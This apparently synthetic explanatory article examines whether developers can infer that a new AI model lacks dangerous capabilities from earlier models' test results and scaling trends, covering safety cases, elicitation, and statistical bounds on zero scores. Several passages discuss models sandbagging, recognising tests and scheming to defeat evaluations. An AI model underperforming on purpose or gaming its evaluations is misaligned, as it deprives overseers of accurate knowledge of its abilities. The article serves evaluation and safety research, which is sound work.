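# Inferring that a new AI model lacks a capability from earlier models and scaling trends

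## What it means to argue from earlier models and scaling trends

Before releasing a large AI model, developers usually test whether it could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Sometimes a developer wants to reach a conclusion about a new model before finishing those tests, or without running all of them. It may then argue that because an earlier model could not do the dangerous thing, and the new one is only a modest step beyond it, the new one cannot do it either. This is the predecessor argument. The earlier model, which has already been tested, is the predecessor, and the new model is the successor.

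A new model can have a capability that every earlier model in its series lacked, and the step to that model may look no different in advance from the steps before it. Inferring that the new model will also lack the capability is appealing because a slightly larger model is usually only slightly better.

### Training, testing and thresholds

Developers build a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, mainly fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs that succeed at a task or that people prefer). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both phases, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues,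 2024) describes a hypothetical frontier system with a training compute of 10^26 FLOP.

Compute is a rough guide to where new capabilities first appear. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that most dangerous capabilities probably appear first in general-purpose models that need a lot of compute, but that some may appear first in specialised models that need very little.

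Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has such a capability. Asking a model to help build a real weapon would be unsafe, so testers use stand-ins. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Testers name an outcome that must not happen, list the strategies by which a model or its user could bring it about, and design "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. For bioweapons, the proxy might be scoring above 50% on a set of questions about their development. For a model that spreads and earns money on the internet by itself, it might be using only a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

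Testers then try hard to make the model succeed. This effort is called elicitation. They write careful prompts, give the model tools, fine-tune it on human demonstrations, and add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, run code and try again. A full evaluation is the complete set of such tests, rather than a few quick automated checks.

A capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance, ties the results to a decision. If a model reaches it, the developer must have stronger safeguards or a new argument for safety. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. It also counts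 as Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons.

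### Inability among the types of safety argument

Justifying the release of a model takes an argument as well as test results. In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, such an argument takes the form of a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A safety case has an objective (their example is a yearly probability below 10^-7 of an event that kills at least a thousand people), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

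Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four types and explain them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, he does not steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in roughly this order as models grow more powerful.

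The predecessor argument belongs to the first type. Its conclusion is an inability claim, meaning that the model cannot do a specified harmful thing even with its safeguards removed. To support such a claim in the standard way, a developer has to show several things about the model itself. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning good enough to bring out whatever ability it has. Failing those tasks must imply that it would also fail to do the harmful thing. The testers must have been about as inventive as real attackers would be. And the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as people modify it.

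Meeting that requirement about the future involves extrapolation. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a model's abilities from the relation between training compute and capability, and show a "margin of safety" between what the model can do now and what would be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues include a similar margin in their hypothetical safety case. It allows for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, plus further training on the order of a tenth of the pretraining compute. Beyond that, the developer must write a new safety case. Both proposals concern one model and its later modifications, whereas the predecessor argument applies the same kind of forecast to a different model.

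### The argument in four premises

In an invented example, a developer has 60 tasks that together stand for a dangerous capability, and considers a model to have the capability if it solves at least half of them, or 30. Model A solves none. Its successor, Model B, has twice the training compute and a training recipe 1.5 times as efficient, meaning that better algorithms and data let it reach a given performance with two-thirds of the compute the old recipe would need. The developer has not run the tasks on Model B but wants to conclude that it would also solve fewer than 30.

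Written out, the argument runs:

1. The predecessor lacked the capability.
2. The step from the predecessor to the successor is small.
3. Capability changes predictably over a step of that size.
4. Nothing else relevant to the capability changed between the two models.

Conclusion: the successor lacks the capability.

A predictable change can still be large enough to take a model past the threshold, so "predictably" in premise 3 has to mean that the predicted gain leaves the successor below the threshold with some margin. The conclusion would hold if Model B solved 20 of the tasks but would be false if it solved 30. A model would score zero whether it was hopeless at all 60 tasks or got most of the way through half of them, so a zero doesn't show how close it is to the threshold. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to also test easier versions and component parts of the tasks,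 where a weak model still scores something and testers can measure how far it has left to go.

Each premise can fail for different reasons. Premise 1 relies on tests that Model A failed, but a model can fail tests of a capability it has if the testers prompt it badly, if there are too few tasks to reveal a rare success, or if it deliberately underperforms. Premise 2, that the step is small, requires a unit of measurement. The usual one is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data, but both this adjustment and comparisons between different companies' models are hard to get right. Premise 3 can fail because performance on a task sometimes rises far more over one step than the trend predicted. Premise 4 can fail because a new post-training method, or letting the model reason for longer when it runs, can add a great deal of ability that the compute figures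 barely reflect.

Some researchers doubt that any amount of care would fix this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but argue that current methods cannot set an upper bound or reliably forecast what future models will do. If that is right, it undermines both premises 1 and 3. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful. They rate dangerous-capability tests as potentially strong evidence of safety, but only where the margin is large. They give GPT-2, already several generations old when they wrote, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

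The two positions are closer than they look, since few people would demand an upper bound for GPT-2. In its November 2024 *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) argued that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about whether the tests capture the real risk, and whether the threshold is in the right place, then start to matter. This view, which treats confidence as a matter of degree, seems the most useful of the three. It also means that the predecessor argument is weakest when a new model may be near the threshold, which is when a developer most wants to know the answer.

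### Why developers want it, and two ways to use it

Developers argue from earlier models and scaling trends mainly to save time. A full evaluation can take weeks, and the most informative parts are slow. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams work through two research scenarios, with 16 participants on each, and then had graders assess the reports, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

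Releases meanwhile come quickly. OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)|

 on 3 September, the update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model named GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. That is four sets of safety documents in 75 days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds another strain: Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, told the outlet that models were cheating more on tests and learning to recognise them.

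A developer may also have to decide whether to begin or continue a training run, and how well to guard the resulting model against theft, before there is a finished model to test. At that point, most of its evidence comes from earlier models.

A developer can use the argument to replace tests of the successor or to help interpret them. Some company policies and a European code permit replacing the tests under certain conditions. In the running example, this would mean releasing Model B without ever giving it the 60 tasks, and nothing in the procedure would reveal a false premise. If the developer instead runs the tests and uses the comparison with the predecessor to help interpret the results, a surprising result can still overturn the expectation.

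Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains an example of the supporting use. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, partly because its test results "differed only modestly" from those of Mythos 5.1 and because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model. Anthropic compared measured results, which provide much stronger evidence than a comparison of compute. But any error in the earlier judgement, which Anthropic had held "with some uncertainty", would also affect the new one.

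Small steps also add up. Suppose that each successor to Model A solved eight more of the 60 tasks than the model before it. Every release would look like a modest advance on the last, but the fourth would solve 32 and cross the threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, had a similar worry about Mythos 5.2. He thought this increment probably hadn't crossed CB-2 and agreed with Anthropic's decision, but he was not convinced that the method would catch a real step change in advance.

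### Where inability arguments stand in late 2026

In 2024, developers and governments called models safe mainly because they judged them unable to cause serious harm. AISI wrote that August that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. Buhl and colleagues also expected early safety cases to rest on inability, but only for a time, because models would eventually improve enough to cross the thresholds.

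By early 2025 some researchers thought developers would soon be unable to argue that a new model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy models, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article described how quickly tests were becoming too easy for models. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

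The prediction has since come true for some thresholds and not for others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models of that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra, although it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Anyone who had inferred Astra's level from Sol's would have reached a conclusion that OpenAI's tests no longer supported. This does not quite refute the predecessor argument, because OpenAI described Astra as a significant increase over Sol, which made premise 2 doubtful too. But OpenAI learned how large the increase in cyber ability was by testing Astra.

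GPT-6.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed both versions, Astra and the lighter Sol, at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first publicly released model to reach High in self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives results from an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The share of attempts in which the model ran code of its choosing rose from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the version number suggests a small step. With a 50% threshold on that test, like the one in the running example, only GPT-6.2 Astra would have been above the line.

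Google likewise could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds, as Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers now make inability claims mostly about the higher thresholds that remain, such as CB-2 at Anthropic or High self-improvement for GPT-6.2 Sol. Inability claims also form part of other kinds of argument. For example, AISI pointed out in 2024 that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

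## Writing the inference as claims, arguments and evidence

One of the four premises behind the conclusion about Model B is about tests that the developer ran on Model A. The other three are reasons to think the result also holds for Model B. A numbered list makes this difference easy to miss. Safety engineers instead draw an argument as a tree, placing each statement below the one it supports and showing assumptions separately.

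### The parts of the notation

Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a common notation for such trees. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use it in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. One of their examples is small enough to show all the parts.

Suppose a developer claims that its model is bad at finding flaws in software. The developer cannot check this claim directly, so it checks a narrower one, that the model failed a set of flaw-finding tasks. The test scores are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning from the narrower claim to the broader one, and it holds only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real flaw-finding. CAE records that condition as a side-claim next to the argument. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Goemans and colleagues give the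 example of testers who, under commercial pressure, choose tasks that the model does badly on.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that a side-claim is logically a premise like any other. They keep it separate because much of the remaining doubt about an argument often lies in conditions of this kind. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases, a sound step has the form:

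side-claim → (narrower claim → broader claim)

If the side-claim is true, the broader claim follows from the narrower one. If the side-claim is false, the narrower claim may still be true, but the developer can't conclude anything from it about the broader claim.

### A substitution from one model to another

*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a set of standard argument steps from real safety cases. One is substitution, which, according to Goemans and colleagues, turns a claim about an object into a claim about a similar object. The flaw-finding example is a substitution because the developer uses a set of test tasks in place of real software.

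The predecessor argument is also a substitution, from "Model A cannot do this" to "Model B cannot do this". Its side-claim is that the two models are sufficiently similar.

The side-claim needs an exact definition of "sufficiently similar". If the phrase means "about the same size", the side-claim could be true even though Model B has the capability. In the running example, the models can be defined as sufficiently similar if the move from A to B adds fewer than the 30 solved tasks that mark the threshold. The substitution is then simple arithmetic, and the only doubts are whether Model A's true level is near zero and whether the gain is below 30. Giving a number also lets a reviewer ask what supports it, which is hard to do with a phrase like "a modest step".

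The developer has not tested Model B, so it cannot observe the gain. It has to argue for the side-claim from the three remaining premises, which cover the size of the step, the trend in earlier models, and the absence of other relevant changes.

### The tree for Model B

The top claim in the tree is that Model B lacks the capability, even with its safeguards removed and with elicitation as good as a real attacker's. The argument below it is a substitution, supported by the claim that Model A lacked the capability. Beside the substitution is a side-claim that the two models are similar, which splits into three claims, one for each premise.

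| Claim | Evidence under it | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Model A lacked the capability | No solutions in 60 tasks, with records of the prompts, tools and fine-tuning that testers used | Model A had the ability, but testers prompted it badly or it deliberately underperformed |
| The step to Model B is small | Training records showing twice the compute, and measurements showing a recipe 1.5 times as efficient | The developer measured efficiency on other tasks, and the new recipe helps far more with this capability |
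| Capability changes predictably over such a step, and the predicted gain is well below 30 tasks | A trend fitted to earlier models, and a record of how well it forecast their successors | Performance rises in a sharp jump |
| Nothing else relevant changed | A comparison of the two models' data, post-training and tools | A new post-training method adds ability that the compute figures miss |

The only facts about Model B in the table are about how the developer built it, so none of this evidence comes from observing what Model B can do.

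The claim about Model A also rests on a substitution, of the same kind as in the flaw-finding example. Model A's failure on the 60 tasks shows that it lacks the capability only if the tasks represent the capability well. The developer is therefore using the tasks as a proxy for the capability and Model A as a proxy for Model B. If the tasks represent the capability poorly, any resulting error about Model A carries over to the conclusion about Model B.

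The claim that nothing else changed is probably the hardest to support, because the only possible evidence for it is a list of the things the developer thought to compare. Goemans and colleagues face the same difficulty whenever they divide a claim into parts, because they then need another claim that no part is missing. They assume several of these completeness claims without evidence and describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

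### The scaling trend in a cyber safety case

The template Goemans and colleagues propose also includes a scaling trend, but in a much smaller role. Like the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, it goes from possible harms to proxy tasks, and it ends with test results for the model the developer wants to release.

Goemans and colleagues work out in full the branch about someone with technical skills but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The worry is that the model would let this person match a security professional with one to three years' experience at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a string hidden in the target system.

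Low scores on these exercises mean little if the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming. The template's main safeguard is to fine-tune the model on successful solutions, after which a model that was holding back should begin to succeed. Goemans and colleagues list a defeater, D8.3, that a model whose capabilities had jumped suddenly might be able to get around the fine-tuning. They use the scaling trend to answer this defeater. If developers track how a model family's prediction error or task performance changes with size or compute, the pattern may offer "some evidence" against an abrupt jump.

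The trend thus supports confidence in the fine-tuning, and therefore in the low scores that support the inability claim. Without the trend, a developer would still have its test results but somewhat less reason to trust them. In the tree for Model B, by contrast, removing the trend would leave nothing to connect Model A's failures to Model B.

Even a perfectly reliable trend would not rule out sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues note that fine-tuning can fail without any jump in the trend, for instance when the example solutions suit the model poorly or the training does not carry over to new tasks. In 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of deceiving testers by sandbagging. That is harder to assume in late 2026, when evaluators report that models are learning to recognise tests.

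### What light tests of the successor change

Now suppose the developer gives Model B 15 of the 60 tasks, chosen at random, with one standard prompt and no fine-tuning, and Model B solves none of them. The tree then contains an observation of Model B itself, and several defeaters become much weaker.

If Model B could solve half of the tasks when simply asked, it would almost certainly have solved some of these 15. The result therefore rules out a sharp jump past the threshold that shows up under simple prompting. It also makes errors in the compute figures less worrying. Underestimating the new recipe mattered only because Model B might then be much stronger than expected, and the tests would probably have revealed much of that extra strength. They could also have disproved the prediction: if Model B had solved eight of the 15, the developer would have known at once that it was wrong.

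Light tests do not rule out abilities that take work to bring out. Goemans and colleagues describe the most demanding standard of elicitation, in which testers revise prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning over many rounds, and stop only when they no longer see spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. They add that the standard should depend on the attacker, so a threat from unskilled people may call for much less. A single prompt might be a fair test of what a casual user could do with Model B, but it gives little evidence of what a well-funded team could do. A new post-training method could easily produce an ability that appears only when the model has the right tools and enough time.

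Two other defeaters remain. Model B could be underperforming on purpose, and the 60 tasks could represent the capability badly, in which case any sample of 15 would too.

The developer now has to argue that a full evaluation of Model B would find little more than the light tests did. The natural evidence again comes from Model A, for which careful elicitation added little to what a simple prompt achieved. This is another substitution of Model A for Model B, with the side-claim that elicitation helps both models about equally. In the running example this evidence is very weak, because Model A scored zero with both simple prompts and careful elicitation. If testers had instead given credit for partial progress, and careful elicitation had taken Model A from 10% of the steps to 25%, they would know that a light test can understate a model's ability by more than half, and could allow at least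 that much for Model B.

Light tests take little effort for what they rule out, so it is hard to see a good reason to omit them. But they cannot replace a full evaluation when the main worry is poor elicitation.

### How confidence carries through the tree

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and leave probabilities to later research. But someone deciding whether to release a model will want to know how sure the developer is.

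The obvious method is to assign a probability to each part of the argument and multiply them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a step with one narrower claim, the probabilities are 0.8 for the narrower claim, 0.9 for the side-claim and 0.95 for the inference, so the conclusion gets 0.684. If these were the probabilities for Model A's inability, the similarity of the two models and the substitution, the developer would be only 68% confident that Model B lacks the capability, even though each probability is at least 0.8.

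This calculation assumes that the narrower claim and the side-claim are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect them to be, and advise assessing the dependence explicitly when they aren't. They aren't independent in the predecessor argument, because the same problem can make several of its premises false. If the developer is poor at elicitation, it may have missed an ability in Model A. It probably also tested the earlier models in the same way, so the trend fitted to their scores will be wrong too. A new post-training method could make the measured step too small, make the old trend inapplicable, and falsify the claim that nothing else changed.

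Suppose the developer has 90% confidence in each of the four premises. If nothing is known about how the premises are related, the probability that all four hold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is lowest if no two premises ever fail together, because the four 10% doubts then add up to 40%, and highest if they always fail together. Multiplying the four confidences gives 0.9^4, or about 66%, but this assumes the premises are independent. Shared causes push the probability towards the upper end, so multiplying is likely to make the developer too pessimistic.

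That may sound reassuring, but shared causes have the opposite effect when a developer combines several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Say there is a 10% chance that the trend is misleading about Model B, and a 20% chance that the light tests are. If these errors are independent, both will mislead only 2% of the time, and the developer can be 98% confident. Now suppose that 5 percentage points of each doubt come from a single cause, poor elicitation, which would spoil both at once. The chance that both mislead becomes:

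0.05 + (0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.058

The remaining doubt almost triples, and confidence falls to about 94%. A developer that treats overlapping evidence as independent will therefore be too confident. This seems the more dangerous mistake, because developers usually present the trend and the tests as separate reasons for the same conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either multiplying confidences or, more cautiously, adding up the doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use. Both methods give less and less confidence towards the top of the tree, and take little account of how the argument works. Their new method uses different formulas for different relations between claims. Where every claim must hold and the claims build on one another, they multiply confidence in one claim by the conditional probability of the next given that the earlier one is true, and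 so on.

They apply this to an example from earlier work on frontier AI, in which a developer claims it would take a dangerous system offline within a week. Monitoring has to detect the attack (48%), and the developer has to revise its safety case in time (81%) and then remove the system (56%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this figure is exact here, because the later estimates already assume the earlier steps succeeded.

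For Model B, this means asking how likely the step is to be small if Model A did lack the capability, instead of rating each premise by itself. If the developer is 90% sure about Model A, and 95% sure of each of the three later premises given the earlier ones, its confidence that all four premises hold is 0.9 × 0.95^3, or about 77%. That is well above the 66% from simple multiplication, but still far from the near-certainty most people would want before skipping tests for a catastrophic capability.

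When one cause affects several branches, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts depend on which. In their example, a faulty specification can make a program wrong and also spoil the procedure that decides whether the program passed its tests. With probabilities that they say are made up, a wrong program passes about 33% of the time. Checking beforehand that the specification is easy to test against lowers this to about 13%. In a network for Model B, elicitation would play a similar role to the specification, so better elicitation would strengthen several branches at once.

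These numbers are useful mainly for finding which premise the conclusion is most sensitive to, and none of them should be trusted much as a final answer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh evidence by estimating how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They left point estimates out of the main text, partly because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The reviewers who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

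### Building the opposite case

The same review shows another way to challenge an inability argument. Google DeepMind had published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer does not share. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked what was needed. Six reviewers examined the case for about a day a week over three months.

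Barrett and colleagues listed defeaters and also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising in CAE form. In one, they criticised DeepMind's use of its tests, arguing that DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, that the situational-awareness tests were narrow, and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. In another, they criticised DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. In the last, they argued that tests of a product are not enough without assurance about the organisation that makes it.

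They also looked for direct counter-examples. They cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 without anyone having to hide anything. The example weakens DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, though it does not show that Gemini could cause such harm.

According to Barrett and colleagues' review, Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card describes an alert threshold for each critical capability level (DeepMind's term for a capability threshold). If a model does not reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical capability level either. The safety case was also meant to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but it had no measurable criteria for when it would stop applying. The reviewers objected that DeepMind would spend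 those months trying to improve some of the abilities in question, because situational awareness and planning make a product more useful. The same objection applies to other developers who argue from a predecessor, because they assume that nothing else relevant changed while their staff were working to improve the models. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case name the events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update or a jump in measured capability.

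A counter-case for the running example would start from the claim that Model B can solve at least 30 tasks and give the most plausible explanation for it. Perhaps Model A got most of the way through 35 tasks but failed each one because it could not recover from its own mistakes. The developer may then have trained Model B on long tasks that rewarded recovery, and all 35 became solvable at the same time. This explanation combines two defeaters that the table lists separately, a sharp jump and a new post-training method.

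The developer can check each part of this counter-case without a full evaluation. It can read the records of Model A's attempts to see where it failed, and the training records to see whether Model B had practised recovering from mistakes. Testers could also test Model B on that skill alone. If Model A failed early and for many unrelated reasons, the counter-case would no longer hold, and the developer would have a better reason to believe its original conclusion than the score of zero alone.

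## What a predecessor's failed tests establish

Model A solved none of its 60 tasks, but its true success rate could still be above zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 60 more often than not. Before drawing conclusions about Model B from Model A's results, the developer needs to know how high Model A's true rate could be.

### The upper bound from a score of zero

Suppose Model A solves each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, meaning that its result on one gives no information about its result on another. The probability that it fails all 60 is then (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

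p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the true rate were above 5%, a score of zero would occur less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers make a similar calculation when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the upper limit on the rate for n participants is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The same rule gives the 5% limit here.

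The usual formula for error bars, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, does not work when a model has no successes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the estimated standard error is then also zero, so the error bar vanishes and the result looks certain. One alternative they recommend is a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. This gives a bound of 4.8% for Model A, so the choice between sound methods makes little difference.

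Both figures are far below the 50% threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% would fail all 60 independent tasks about once in 10^18 tries, so if the developer is wrong about Model A, chance is almost certainly not the reason.

The tasks may not be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. Related questions give less information about that population, and if a model always passes or fails a whole group together, the group counts as a single observation. If the 60 tasks were 15 variations on each of four software flaws, and the model passed or failed each set together, the developer would have only four observations. The bound would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, and zero successes would no longer rule out a model above the threshold.

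Real tasks are rarely that similar, but the effect can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error. The developer can't estimate the effect from Model A's results, because 60 zeros look the same whether or not the tasks are related, so it has to judge from how the designers wrote the tasks. Repeated attempts don't solve the problem. Ten failures on each task would put Model A's average success rate on those 60 tasks below about 0.5%, but the developer would have learned nothing about other tasks.

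Some tasks may also be impossible. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives a model a fault reported in real software and checks its repair automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that required the exact wording of a warning message the model could not see. OpenAI paid for a large screening effort and kept 500 tasks. But its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined the tasks that models still often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If 31 of the 60 tasks in the running example were broken in this way, no model could pass 30 of them, however capable. The developer should therefore check that a human expert can pass each task under the same conditions.

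### Progress below the floor

When a test is too hard for every model, they all score zero, so the test doesn't show how they differ. This floor effect is a problem for premise 3, which depends on a trend.

Suppose Model A has a true success rate of 1%, the model before it 0.1%, and the one before that 0.01%. There is about an even chance that all three would score zero on the 60 tasks, even though each model succeeds ten times as often as the one before it. Another tenfold rise would take Model B to 10%. But three zeros would fit a flat trend just as well, so the developer could not estimate the rate of improvement from them.

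One remedy is to include easier tasks in the test. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking exercises from competitions, records how long the first human team took to solve each one. The agents tested succeeded at least once on 73% of the exercises first solved within 11 minutes, and on none that took longer. Every agent would have scored zero on a test made up only of the longer exercises.

Testers can also give partial credit. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had already completed 16. Counting only finished attacks would have shown a jump from 0 to 30% and missed this earlier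 progress.

A failed test can mislead, even with partial credit, if the model gets stuck before it reaches the steps that test the capability in question. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Testing the later steps separately would avoid this problem.

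The remaining option is to make many more attempts. Testers need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model with a 0.1% success rate. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt cost around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $30,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Some forecasting methods start from such rare successes.

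Scores at the floor also hide sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing models at regular intervals of general capability and investigating any unexpected drop or plateau, since a stronger model that does no better may be underperforming on purpose. The developer can't use this check if every model scores zero.

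### Retesting the predecessor with current tools

A score describes a model together with the prompts, tools and budget testers gave it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) explicitly warns that its results, from four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Someone could later build a better agent from the same model.

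OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, with an early scaffold that retrieved text for the model to read, and 28.3% with another scaffold called CodeR. A model with a 2.7% success rate would score zero on 60 independent tasks about one time in five. Testers who got that result would have reported an upper bound of 4.9% on its success rate. That bound would have been correct for the early scaffold, but GPT-4's score with CodeR was nearly six times as high.

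*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports a larger gap. Its agents solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 29% and 40% in earlier studies. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but they affect the GPT-4 comparison less.

Therefore, if people will use Model B with better tools than testers had for Model A, the developer has to test Model A again with the new tools. Suppose Model A now solves nine tasks instead of none, and the trend predicts that Model B will solve 12 more than Model A. The forecast for Model B rises from 12 to 21, and the margin below the threshold of 30 shrinks from 18 tasks to nine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations in February 2026 and tested key models again. Their scores rose significantly, and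 Epoch's default graph now leaves out the old results.

Newer tools don't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and found that neither outperformed them with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Model A might also score zero on a retest, which would strengthen premise 1.

The token budget also matters. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so none would have finished in a test capped at 10 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. One matched budget isn't enough, because newer models usually gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. If a developer assumes that a larger budget would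 help Model B only as much as it helped Model A, it will probably underestimate Model B.

Outsiders often can't tell how hard testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities, which is called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models released in 2025. It found some details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. If one of those five reported that a model scored zero on a test, it would be hard to use that score to infer what a later model can't do without testing the earlier model again.

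### Choosing a predecessor

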